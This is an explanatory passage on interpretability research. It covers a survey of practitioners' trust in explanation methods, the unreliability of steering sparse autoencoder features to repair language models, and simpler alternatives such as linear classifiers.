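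They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, most often heatmaps and similar scores for input features. About 44% said the explanations had helped significantly, and another 32% said moderately. But 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. People who had found the methods useful may have been more likely to respond, and a convincing but wrong explanation can also feel helpful.

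Repairing a language model often means raising or lowering the strength of a sparse autoencoder feature. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) mention one case in which researchers improved the code a model wrote by adjusting features for regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. But they conclude that such interventions are currently too unreliable for debugging. The same adjustment can work on one input and fail on another, or have unintended effects on the model's behaviour. They also cite a feature for refusing harmful requests that researchers identified in chat conversations but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

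Simpler methods, such as the partly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues, have sometimes performed nearly as well as sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. A developer who already knows which behaviour to look for can collect labelled examples and train a linear classifier, as TCAV does. An autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows what to label, but then the developer has no labelled examples to check the feature or the repair against.
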